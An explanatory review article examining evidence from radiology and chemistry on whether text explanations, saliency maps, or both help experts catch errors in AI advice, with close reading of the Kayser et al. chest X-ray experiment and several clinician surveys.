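# Do text explanations and saliency maps help experts review AI outputs? Evidence from radiology and synthetic chemistry

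## What does an expert reviewer see, and what counts as help?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. It is needed because the neural networks that now read medical images and plan chemical syntheses compute their outputs from millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find the reasons for an output by inspecting those numbers. In hospitals and laboratories, a doctor or chemist usually examines the output and can accept, change or reject it before anyone acts on it. This arrangement is called human-in-the-loop review, and the output under review is called AI advice.

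Developers often attach an explanation to the AI's advice, hoping it will help the expert decide better. A text explanation is a written reason, such as "opacity at the base of the right lung, compatible with pneumonia". A saliency map is a colour overlay marking the parts of the input that some method scores as important to the model's output. A combined explanation shows both for the same advice. AI products for radiology are already on the market, and *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Radiology also has controlled experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, whereas most of the evidence in chemistry consists of experts rating what a program proposed.

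### A chest X-ray and a reaction step

An experiment in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the doctor's task. The participant sees a chest X-ray, some context on the patient, one suggested finding such as "Pneumonia" and, in most conditions, an explanation. The participant then rates the finding as "Not present", "Maybe present" or "Definitely present".

Pneumonia fills air spaces in the lung with fluid, so the affected part looks whiter than it should. Radiologists call such a white area an opacity. To answer, the doctor must decide whether there is an opacity, and then whether pneumonia is the best explanation for it, since a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) or fluid backing up from a failing heart can also whiten the image. A text explanation can address both decisions, while a saliency map mainly addresses the first because it only indicates where to look.

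The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Three radiologists set the answer key by majority vote. The researchers dropped every case in which one radiologist chose "definitely" and another chose "not present", but the radiologists' pairwise agreement was still only moderate, with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An "error" in this study therefore means disagreement with a majority that was sometimes two to one.

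In retrosynthesis, a chemist starts with the molecule someone wants to make, called the target, and works backwards one reaction at a time until all the starting materials can be bought. Reaction prediction works forwards, from the starting materials to the likely product. Many programs for both tasks represent molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. For example, ethanol is CCO, which shows two carbons and an oxygen and leaves the hydrogens implicit. Because SMILES is text, developers can apply the methods of language models to it.

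Suppose the target is the painkiller paracetamol, CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1, and a program proposes to make it from 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. The chemist checks whether this reaction gives paracetamol. The anhydride could react with either the nitrogen or the oxygen in 4-aminophenol, but only reaction at the nitrogen gives paracetamol. The nitrogen reacts much more readily, and this is a textbook route. The chemist also checks whether the conditions would damage another part of the molecule and whether the step fits the ones before and after it. The chemist then accepts the step, changes a reagent or rejects the step. An explanation might colour the nitrogen using atom attribution, which scores each atom's contribution to the prediction, and add a sentence about the nitrogen attacking the anhydride.

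Chemists can test an expert's verdict by running the reaction, which is a firmer test than a vote among radiologists. But that takes time and materials, which is probably why ratings are so common in chemistry.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Grad-CAM is the most common method in research on saliency maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found it in 57.4% of them. Kayser and colleagues also used it in their 2024 experiment. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, which are image models that pass small filters over a picture, layer after layer.

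The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers. Each number measures how strongly one learned pattern is present in one part of the image. The rest of the network uses these maps to compute a score for each class, such as "pneumonia". Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a location. The fully connected layers that often follow lose the spatial layout.

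The calculation begins with the score for a class *c*, written $y^c$, before the network converts it to a probability. For every cell of every feature map, the method computes a gradient, that is, how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose a little. It then averages the gradients over all *Z* cells of feature map *k*, which gives a single weight for that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

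A large positive weight means that more of pattern *k* would, on average, push the pneumonia score up. The method multiplies each feature map $A^k$ by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero. Engineers write that last operation as ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, software enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

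Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where the first map holds 4 and the second holds 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the cell lights up. In a cell where they hold 1 and 6, the total is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which the method sets to zero, and the cell stays dark. The second cell held evidence against pneumonia, according to this calculation, but the reviewer never sees it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because their maps sometimes spread beyond the object in question without this step. That is sensible for finding a cat in a photograph, but less obviously so for a doctor, who has to weigh the signs against a diagnosis as well as the signs for it.

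The saliency map is also coarse. The image network in the 2024 experiment ends in feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so the saliency map has only 49 values. On an X-ray scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, each cell is 224 ÷ 7 = 32 pixels wide. If the image spans 35 cm of the patient, each cell covers 5 cm by 5 cm, far larger than a small lung nodule. The overlay looks much finer because enlarging the map blends neighbouring cells into smooth contours, but this adds no information. Some networks produce finer maps, such as those in the original paper, whose 14 by 14 cells would each be 16 pixels wide on the same image.

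A sharper map would not explain the model's output either. A red patch over the lower right lung is equally consistent with a model responding to an opacity there and with one responding to a tube lying across the same spot.

### Where the written reason comes from

Text seems to fill this gap, so it matters how a model comes to write it. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, built the type of generator that the 2024 experiment used. They took example explanations from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,827 radiology reports. Radiologists often use phrases such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for" when they link an observation to a diagnosis. The researchers extracted 38,003 explanatory sentences using a list of such phrases and rules about which findings can serve as evidence for which diagnoses. One researcher checked a sample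 of 100 and judged 92 correct.

The generator first uses an image network to compute the feature maps and label each of ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive. For each uncertain or positive diagnosis, a language model then receives the feature maps, the full set of predictions and the name of the diagnosis, and produces a sentence word by word. The label is set before the text is generated, and no later step lets the text change it. If the image network wrongly outputs "pneumonia", the language model still receives that word and produces the sort of sentence that radiologists write about pneumonia.

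Training makes this worse. The generator learns to reproduce radiologists' sentences and sees only diagnoses that the reports support, but in use it will also have to explain false ones. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira argue in *WeNLEX* (2026) that such training produces text that matches the human annotators' reasoning, which is not necessarily the image model's. Their alternative converts each generated sentence back into an image, runs the image model on it, and trains the generator until the model's internal features and prediction resemble those for the original X-ray. This ties the text to the model, but a sentence could still pass the test by containing enough to trigger the same label, without describing what triggered it in the original X-ray.

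A model that writes a chain of reasoning reverses the order, giving a long passage of observations first and the answer last. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in two stages. They first recorded radiologists thinking aloud over 100 X-rays, with 7 to 12 minutes of audio per case. This was far too little training data, so they had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style and trained their own model to imitate the rewritten reports.

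In one example printed by Myronenko and colleagues, the original report is a few lines long and mentions a chest tube, a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a small collection of fluid with a nearby opacity, an enlarged heart and a clear left side. The rewritten version describes the whole chest in the first person. It adds that the trachea appears open and that the clavicles, shoulder blades and ribs appear normal, though the original report mentions neither the trachea nor the bones. The rewriting model was instructed to comment on each region but had only the report's text to work from. Myronenko and colleagues concede that the added length can bring in noise such as "mild speculation", but expect volume and variety to outweigh it. They may be right, but a model trained on such text also learns to write "the ribs appear normal" routinely, and a reviewer will take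 that sentence for an observation.

In the second stage, the model is rewarded when the abnormalities in its output match the labels for the case. Nobody supplies a correct chain of reasoning, and this reward does not check the individual steps against the image. Sharma and colleagues address the shortage of data more directly, with 103,592 spoken reasoning traces from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. A model can learn from these traces what radiologists noticed, but the text it writes may still not describe its own computation. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier findings that such text is often disconnected from what the model computes.

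### Correctness, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good or bad in several ways, which the literature has often conflated. In the 2024 experiment, Kayser and colleagues define explanation correctness as how far the information in an explanation is clinically and factually right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two other properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

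An invented case shows how an explanation's correctness, plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose an image network has learned that X-rays from portable machines often come from very sick patients, and it scores pneumonia largely by the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. The patient does have pneumonia in the right lower lung, and the text explanation reads, "Opacity in the right lower lung, compatible with pneumonia." This is correct, and any doctor would find it plausible, but it is entirely unfaithful because the opacity played no part in the prediction. Changing "right" to "left" would make the explanation incorrect, but a doctor in a hurry might find it just as plausible. A saliency map that highlights the corner of the image would look absurd, but it would be faithful, at least roughly. It would also be the most useful of the three explanations to a hospital deciding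 whether to keep the software.

An explanation's correctness is also separate from the correctness of the advice. The text may describe a real opacity while the diagnosis is wrong, because the opacity comes from a collapsed part of the lung. For wrong advice, Kayser and colleagues asked their three radiologists to rate from 1 to 7 how correctly the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. An explanation could therefore score well while supporting a false conclusion.

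A reviewer can check correctness against the X-ray and can tell directly whether an explanation seems plausible, but cannot assess faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

### What the studies measure

Preference is the easiest outcome to collect. Participants rank the kinds of explanation or rate how useful each one was. Trust usually comes from a questionnaire with statements such as "I trusted this AI". Agreement is the share of cases in which the participant follows the AI's advice. Accuracy is the share in which the participant's decision is right, and careful researchers report it separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Time runs from when the case appears to when the participant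 answers.

Reviewers can fail in two ways, each of which lowers one of the two accuracy figures. Over-reliance, or accepting wrong AI advice, lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong, while under-reliance, or rejecting right advice, lowers accuracy when the AI is right. Agreement does not distinguish between them. The advice in the 2024 experiment was right in 70% of cases, so suppose three reviewers, who can only accept or reject advice, each see 100 cases, 70 with right advice and 30 with wrong advice.

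| Reviewer | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Agreement | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 70% | 86% | 67% | 80% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 70% | 71% | 33% | 60% |
| C | 70 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Reviewers A and B agree with the AI equally often, but A is right in 20 more cases. Reviewer C always agrees with the AI, so the final answers are the same as they would be without C's review.

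Overall accuracy can mislead too. An explanation might make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, good or bad. If the advice were right in 70 cases and wrong in 30, they would make 7 more correct decisions in the first group and 3 fewer in the second. Overall accuracy would rise by 4 points, although they would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. If the advice were right only half the time, the same explanation would not change overall accuracy. Kayser and colleagues chose the 70% figure to include enough errors without making the AI seem useless. Because overall accuracy depends partly on that choice, it helps to see the results for right and wrong advice separately.

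Preference and trust have a more basic defect as measures. They record the participant's impression of the explanation, and a plausible explanation of wrong advice can make a good impression. Müller notes that the ranking of two explanation methods can even reverse when researchers measure performance instead of collecting ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, found that explanations that highlight image regions are more often associated with better perceptions among clinicians, but that their link to clinicians' decisions is less clear. Because C is the fastest reviewer, saving time should count as a benefit only if accuracy holds up.

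To show that an explanation helped, a study has to compare reviewers' accuracy when they see the explanation with their accuracy when they see the same advice without it. If the comparison is with a doctor working alone, a gain might come entirely from the advice. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition without them.

An explanation can improve reviewers' accuracy without being faithful to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

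## Do clinicians rate text with a saliency map more highly than either alone?

Doctors usually explain a diagnosis to each other in words. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018), in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, argued that AI systems should do the same. They thought that machine learning specialists want to know how a model works, whereas doctors want the sort of explanation they get from colleagues. They accepted that people often construct these explanations after the decision and may misdescribe how they reached it, but thought that doctors were satisfied with them anyway. To test this, they asked five doctors to score text explanations, saliency maps and the two together.

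### Five doctors and 30 hip fractures

Gale and colleagues started with an image network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays about as well as a radiologist. They added a text generator with a 26-word vocabulary and trained it on templated sentences. To produce these sentences, a radiologist labelled 4,010 fractures with their displacement (how far the broken ends had moved out of line) and a few other features, such as whether the bone had broken into several fragments. Software then inserted the labels and the fracture's location into a standard sentence.

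The same radiologist checked the generated sentences for 200 fractures. The location was appropriate in 90% of the sentences and the description of the fracture in 98%. For the original hospital reports, the figures were 99% for location and 78% for description, which was lower mainly because the writers often left the description out. The generated sentences were therefore mostly correct, at least for X-rays that really showed a fracture.

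For the survey, the researchers chose 30 X-rays, ten each with mild, moderate and severe displacement. The doctors had three to seven years of experience since graduating. For each X-ray, they saw a saliency map, a generated sentence, and both together. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of an image. The doctors scored each type of explanation from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). Maps alone averaged 4.4, sentences alone 7.0, and the combination 8.8.

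These averages are all multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole-number scores would be, so each of the five doctors may have given just one score to each type of explanation. The 8.8 would then be the average of four nines and an eight. Gale and colleagues report no significance test, but scores ranged from 2 to 6 for maps, from 6 to 8 for sentences and from 8 to 9 for the combination, so no doctor scored a map above a sentence or a sentence above the combination.

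The scoring task is a bigger limitation than the small number of doctors. Gale and colleagues told the doctors to assume that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, which was sensible because a doctor who already trusts the source has little reason to examine the explanation. But the doctors made no diagnoses themselves, and all 30 X-rays showed real fractures. They had no wrong diagnoses to catch, so the scores measure how satisfied they were with explanations of correct ones. The sentences also described the fracture in more detail than the diagnosis did, and a doctor might have valued that detail without finding the diagnosis better supported.

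### Text keeps its lead, but the map does not always add to it

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a newer and larger survey, gave a different result for the combination. It showed 33 participants chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and various explanations, some of which marked the disease with a bounding box (a plain rectangle drawn on the image) instead of a saliency map. About 15% of the participants were medical students and only 12% specialised in radiology. The participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the information was complete and whether they could use the explanation in practice.

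| Explanation shown with the AI diagnosis | Completeness | Practical use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.03 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| Heatmap and report | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Bounding box and report | 3.91 | 3.88 |

Adding a heatmap to the report lowered both ratings, while adding a box raised both. Doctors may therefore like having a picture with the text only if the picture is clear. A box marks one place, but with a heatmap the reader has to judge how much of the coloured area matters. Readers may also think the colour is in the wrong place. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers with training in interpreting X-rays disagreed with the AI's heatmap 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly only 22.2% of the time.

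Wagner and Schlippe took their examples from several data sets and systems, and participants saw only two diagnoses with each type of explanation, one correct and one incorrect. A single poor example could therefore have lowered the score for a whole type. In one published example, the AI diagnosis is atelectasis, but the accompanying report never mentions it and describes a small pneumothorax instead.

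Other rankings also put text ahead of maps, with no clear gain from the combination. In the 2024 experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked text alone slightly above the combination and maps alone last, below no explanation. The pattern also appeared outside imaging in *CHiRPE* (2026), where five clinicians rated explanations of a program that analyses clinical text. On a scale of 1 to 7 for how well each format matched their own way of understanding symptoms, heatmaps over the words averaged 2.4, a written narrative 5.8, and a graph with a narrative 6.0. The top four formats for ease of understanding, which included both the narrative and the graph with a narrative, did not differ statistically significantly on that measure.

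Small panels can also disagree completely. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five gastroenterologists which explanation they preferred and got five different answers, one of which was "no explanations". The near-unanimity of the five doctors in the hip-fracture study is some evidence that they did like the combination, but weaker evidence that five other doctors would like it with a different text generator and a different kind of map.

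### Does a longer written reason save time?

If doctors mainly value the text, a fuller text might help them more. In a study without saliency maps, Myronenko and colleagues tested their chest X-ray model, which writes a long chain of reasoning, with two US radiologists who each had at least ten years in practice. The radiologists read ten X-rays, eight of them abnormal, and first dictated a report on each without AI. After a short distraction, they saw the same X-ray with the model's list of abnormalities and could revise their report. After another distraction, they saw it again with the full reasoning text and a finished report that they could copy, check and edit.

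For abnormal X-rays, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes by hand to about 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and the finished report. Normal X-rays took about the same time either way, since hospital software already supplies a template for a normal report. The radiologists mostly disagreed that the list of abnormalities saved time, because they still had to find and describe each abnormality themselves. With the full reasoning, they mostly agreed that the AI saved time and rated their confidence about half a point higher than with the list, on a five-point scale.

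Three minutes is a large saving, but this design can't establish that the reasoning text produced it. The order of the conditions never changed, so the radiologists had already reported on each X-ray and had a chance to revise that report before they saw the reasoning. They would probably have been faster on a third look even without AI. They also had a finished report to copy, which saves dictation even for someone who skips the reasoning. A fairer test would vary the order, use different X-rays in each condition, and give some readers the finished report without the reasoning.

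Myronenko and colleagues also did not check the final reports against a reference diagnosis, so the faster reports may have been better, worse or the same. The radiologists agreed with the statement that the AI had not biased them toward incorrect conclusions, but a radiologist misled by the AI would presumably agree too. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed the model. Their discussion of limitations covers the model and its training data but not the design of the reader study.

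### Adding up 51 studies

These studies are small, but the 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations in medical imaging. For each outcome, the reviewers classified the effect of the explanations in the studies that explicitly measured that outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
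| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results look encouraging except in the last row, which covers safety. The reviewers use that term for whether explanations reduce over-reliance. A study can test this by deliberately including wrong diagnoses and counting how often clinicians follow them. Only 6 of the 51 studies tested it explicitly, of which two found a benefit and two found harm. Both benefits came from explanations that the researchers had designed specifically to make doctors deliberate.

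In the trust row, "positive" means only that trust went up, whether or not the trust was warranted. Of the seven imaging studies in a separate 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, only four found higher trust, while two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive.

The 23 positive results out of 34 in the row for decisions may not all reflect a benefit from explanations, though this row seems to be the strongest evidence that they help. Ud Din and colleagues accept comparisons either with AI advice that lacks an explanation or with no AI at all. In one study that they cite as positive, neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI advice alone and 88.5% with advice and a saliency map, so nearly all of the gain came from the advice. The table also counts every study once, regardless of its size.

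Most of the studies are small, with between 1 and 118 participants and a median of 10, and the participants in the largest were not experts. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These ratings partly reflect sample size, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The risk ratings and the counts of study designs each add up to 52, but the review included 51 studies. This suggests that the reviewers counted one study twice or left in one they had meant to remove, though a difference of one study would not change the overall pattern.

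A larger gap for the question of combining text with a saliency map is that the review has no category for text explanations and includes neither the hip-fracture survey nor the 2024 experiment. In 37 of its 51 studies, the explanations scored the importance of parts of the input, usually as a heatmap, so the totals mostly describe how clinicians respond to visual explanations.

### How ratings can rise while decisions stay the same

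Clinicians may rate AI assistance highly in a survey even when it does not change the diagnosis, and sometimes the reason is harmless. An expert who has already reached the right diagnosis cannot improve on it but may still welcome agreement. Myronenko and colleagues found that the AI raised the radiologists' confidence even when it only confirmed their own conclusion.

More worryingly, doctors may be responding to features that right and wrong explanations share. Suppose a fold of skin casts a line across the neck of the femur on an X-ray, and an image network labels it a fracture. The saliency map highlights the neck of the femur, and the text generator describes a mildly displaced fracture there. The map and the text agree, and the text reads like a radiology report. A doctor could reasonably give this explanation the same 9 out of 10 as one for a real fracture. The doctor has to look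 at the bone to find the mistake, and a satisfying explanation may make that seem less necessary. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that reports scored well on completeness because doctors know the format, but wrong reports use the same format.

Their survey results hint at this problem. The combination of a bounding box and a report had the highest ratings, but 32% of the diagnoses participants made with it were false and another 20% were partly false. Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to error rates in a hospital. They do show that participants still made many errors with the explanation they rated highest.

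Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often rated their understanding of explanations higher than their measured understanding. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work in which users' preferences did not correlate with how well they could predict what a model would do.

Ratings are still the right evidence for whether doctors find a format confusing or would use it, since doctors are the best authority on that. In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, heatmaps alone scored below no explanation at all for understandability, speed and practical use, which is a good reason not to show them to doctors on their own. Experts can also check particular statements against the image, as the radiologist did for the 200 hip fractures and the two chest radiologists did when they marked the AI down for reporting a tube that was not there. Developers can use comments like these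 to identify what to fix. But ratings cannot show whether doctors catch more wrong diagnoses with text and a map together.

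## Did text plus saliency maps improve clinicians' reading of chest X-rays?

In the 2024 experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants on average judged AI advice about as accurately with both a text explanation and a saliency map as with only one or neither. However, the effect differed between correct and incorrect advice. Text alone led participants to accept more of the AI's mistakes, and adding a saliency map removed that harm. The combination also did best when a good explanation came with correct advice or a poor one came with incorrect advice. That last result is the main reason to combine the two, but it is weaker than it first appears.

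### Eighty X-rays in four batches

Each of the 85 participants judged 80 X-rays in four batches of 20. One batch came with AI advice alone, and the other three added a saliency map, a text explanation, or both. In every batch, 14 of the 20 suggestions were right. The researchers randomised the order of the batches and rotated the X-rays between conditions across participants, so that no condition had easier images than the others.

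One image network produced all the advice, but participants thought they were using four AI systems, each with its own name and colour. The researchers did this so that a participant who lost faith in the saliency maps, for example, would not carry that distrust into the next batch. They also imposed three-minute breaks and doubled the pay of the best-scoring fifth of participants.

*Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account of the experiment, including who took part. The researchers invited those of the 223 applicants who did well on a quiz about three X-rays. About 39% of the participants were training to become radiologists and 28% were medical students. Most of the others were doctors in other specialties or in their first years after medical school. The researchers wanted people who could read an X-ray but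 would still pay attention to the AI, so they excluded practising radiologists, because earlier work suggested that specialists dismiss AI advice more readily.

For the same reason, participants did not make their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. Seeing the advice first encourages people to engage with the AI, but it also encourages them to rely on it. Every batch came with AI advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice itself helped.

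The radiologists who set the answer key also rated the correctness of every map, text explanation and pairing of the two for 160 cases. The researchers chose 80 of these cases so that good and bad explanations were both well represented. This makes the effect of a bad explanation easier to detect, but the mix in a hospital would be different.

The text generator wrote a reason for whatever label it received, so all 24 wrong suggestions in the experiment came with supporting text.

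### How the researchers compared the conditions

The experiment produced up to 6,800 answers, but they are not 6,800 independent pieces of evidence. Answers from one participant tend to resemble each other, as do answers about one X-ray. Kayser and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates the probability *P* of a correct answer while allowing for both:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 (T \times A) + \beta_4 (T \times E) + \beta_5 (T \times E \times A) + u_{\text{participant}} + u_{\text{image}}$$

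Here *A* is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, *T* is the kind of explanation, and *E* is the explanation's correctness compared with the average for its kind. The term $T \times A$ allows an explanation type, such as text, to help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. The term $T \times E \times A$ allows a more correct explanation to have opposite effects in those two cases. The last two terms represent the participant's skill and the difficulty of the X-ray.

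The X-rays varied in difficulty much more than the participants varied in skill. The estimated variances were 0.295 and 0.059, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.54 and 0.24. If an average participant has a 67% chance of judging an average X-ray correctly, that chance falls to about 54% on an X-ray one standard deviation harder. A participant one standard deviation less skilled would still have a 61% chance on the average X-ray. Because difficulty varied this much and only 24 X-rays had wrong advice, a few unusual ones could move the results.

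### Text alone let more wrong advice through

The thesis gives the model's estimate of accuracy in each condition:

| Cases | No explanation | Map | Text | Map and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| AI right | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| AI wrong | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |

None of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant. All four overall figures are below 70%, which is what a participant would have scored by accepting every suggestion. These doctors and students gained by rejecting a fair number of wrong suggestions, but they lost more by rejecting correct ones.

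The differences are in the last row, where the advice was wrong. Participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both text and a map. They were also less accurate than those with a map alone, by 6.2 points according to Kayser and colleagues, although the figures in the table give 6.7. Both gaps are significant at the 5% level. Out of 100 wrong suggestions, participants would accept about 54 with text, 47 with a map and 46 with both.

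Kayser and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alleviate the over-reliance caused by text, which is a fair reading of the numbers. But participants caught about as many of the AI's mistakes with text and saliency maps together (53.7%) as with no explanation (52.7%), so a hospital that only wanted to prevent over-reliance on text could leave out the text.

The evidence that text alone is worse than no explanation is slightly weaker than the evidence that it is worse than text plus saliency maps. The gap between text alone and no explanation is 6.3 points, but it seems to be significant only at the looser 10% level.

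The scoring makes over-reliance look more serious than it may have been. Kayser and colleagues counted both "Maybe present" and "Definitely present" as positive in the radiologists' answer key, and presumably did the same with the participants' answers. If so, answering "maybe" to a false suggestion of pneumonia counted as an error. Only about a third of the participants' positive answers were "definitely", so many of the errors on wrong advice were probably failures to rule something out rather than confident misdiagnoses. The instructions defined "maybe" as a finding worth mentioning in the report. In a hospital, such an answer might lead to an unnecessary scan, which is a real harm but a smaller one than treating a disease the patient doesn't have.

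### Good and bad reasons for right and wrong advice

To find out when explanations help, Kayser and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was in the more correct or the less correct half of explanations of its type. They illustrate each of the four resulting combinations with an X-ray.

They call a poor explanation of wrong advice *revealing*, because it can expose the mistake. In their example, the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis, and the text reads, "Streaky opacities in the lung bases likely reflect atelectasis." The radiologists gave the explanations for this case low ratings. Participants who saw these explanations were more likely to reject the advice than those who saw the advice alone.

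A good explanation of wrong advice is *misleading*. Here the AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung). The text explanation describes opacities around the centre of both lungs, heavier on the right, and lists fluid, infection, inhaled material and bleeding as possible causes. The radiologists rated this explanation highly, and participants who saw it were more likely to accept the wrong suggestion.

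A *confusing* explanation is a poor explanation of correct advice. For example, the AI correctly suggests aspiration (food or fluid inhaled into the lungs), but the text puts atelectasis first and mentions aspiration only as an alternative. Participants did worse with confusing explanations than with none.

Finally, a good explanation of right advice is called *convincing*. In one example, the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the text reads, "Right lower lobe opacity is likely atelectasis, but pneumonia is a possibility." Most participants accepted the suggestion, especially when text was the only explanation, even though the text favours atelectasis.

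The wording of these texts may help explain why people over-relied on them. Kayser and colleagues suggest that text sounds assertive or human, but three of the four sentences are quite tentative and list several possible causes, as radiologists often do. A generator that has learned to write this way can describe an opacity accurately and add whatever label it was given to the list of causes. The haemorrhage sentence would still be reasonable if the true cause were any of the other three it lists. A doctor who checks it against the X-ray will find the opacities and may take them as evidence of haemorrhage.

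The four situations had quite different effects on accuracy:

| Advice | Explanation | No explanation | Map | Text | Map and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less correct (revealing) | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Wrong | More correct (misleading) | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Right | Less correct (confusing) | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Right | More correct (convincing) | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |

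For the column without explanations, the researchers sorted the X-rays by the average rating of the explanations that other participants saw.

The largest drop is in the second row. When the advice was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, accuracy fell to 40.9%, which is 10.1 points lower than with no explanation and below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The table also shows that participants responded less to the quality of text than to the quality of maps, at least when the AI was right. The X-rays with better explanations must have been easier, because even participants who saw no explanation did 7.1 points better on the X-rays in the last row than on those in the row above. The gap between those rows was hardly larger with text, at 7.4 points, but it was 13.5 points with maps and 16.9 with both. Participants apparently noticed when a map was poor and trusted the AI less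 as a result, but they were more forgiving of poor text.

That helps when the map is poor because the AI is wrong. But when the AI was right and only its map was poor, participants rejected good advice. In the third row, accuracy was 5.5 points lower with maps than with no explanation.

### Does the advantage of the combination hold up?

Kayser and colleagues pool the revealing and convincing cases, in which the explanation and the advice are either both correct or both incorrect. In these cases, accuracy with text plus maps was 76.5%, which was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with maps alone. (One caption in the paper wrongly attributes the 76.5% to text alone.) In the mismatched cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with maps alone than with no explanation. It was 3.9 points lower with text plus maps, but this difference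 narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

Elsewhere, Kayser and colleagues write that accuracy with the combination rises by 4.3 points in the matching cases, without saying what they are comparing it with. The 4.3 is probably a slip, because the surrounding sentences all compare explanations with no explanation, and the combination's gain over no explanation is 6.3 points.

Even so, 6.3 points may be too high. In the convincing cases, the combination was 5.2 points better than no explanation (82.5% against 77.3%). In the revealing cases, it was 3.3 points better (57.7% against 54.4%). An average of these two differences can't exceed 5.2 points. The most likely reason for the higher figure is that the pooled groups contained different mixes of cases. Participants were much more accurate when the AI was right, so a group that received more correct advice would have higher accuracy whatever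 the explanation. The mixes could easily differ because the researchers divided the cases into more and less correct separately for each kind of explanation.

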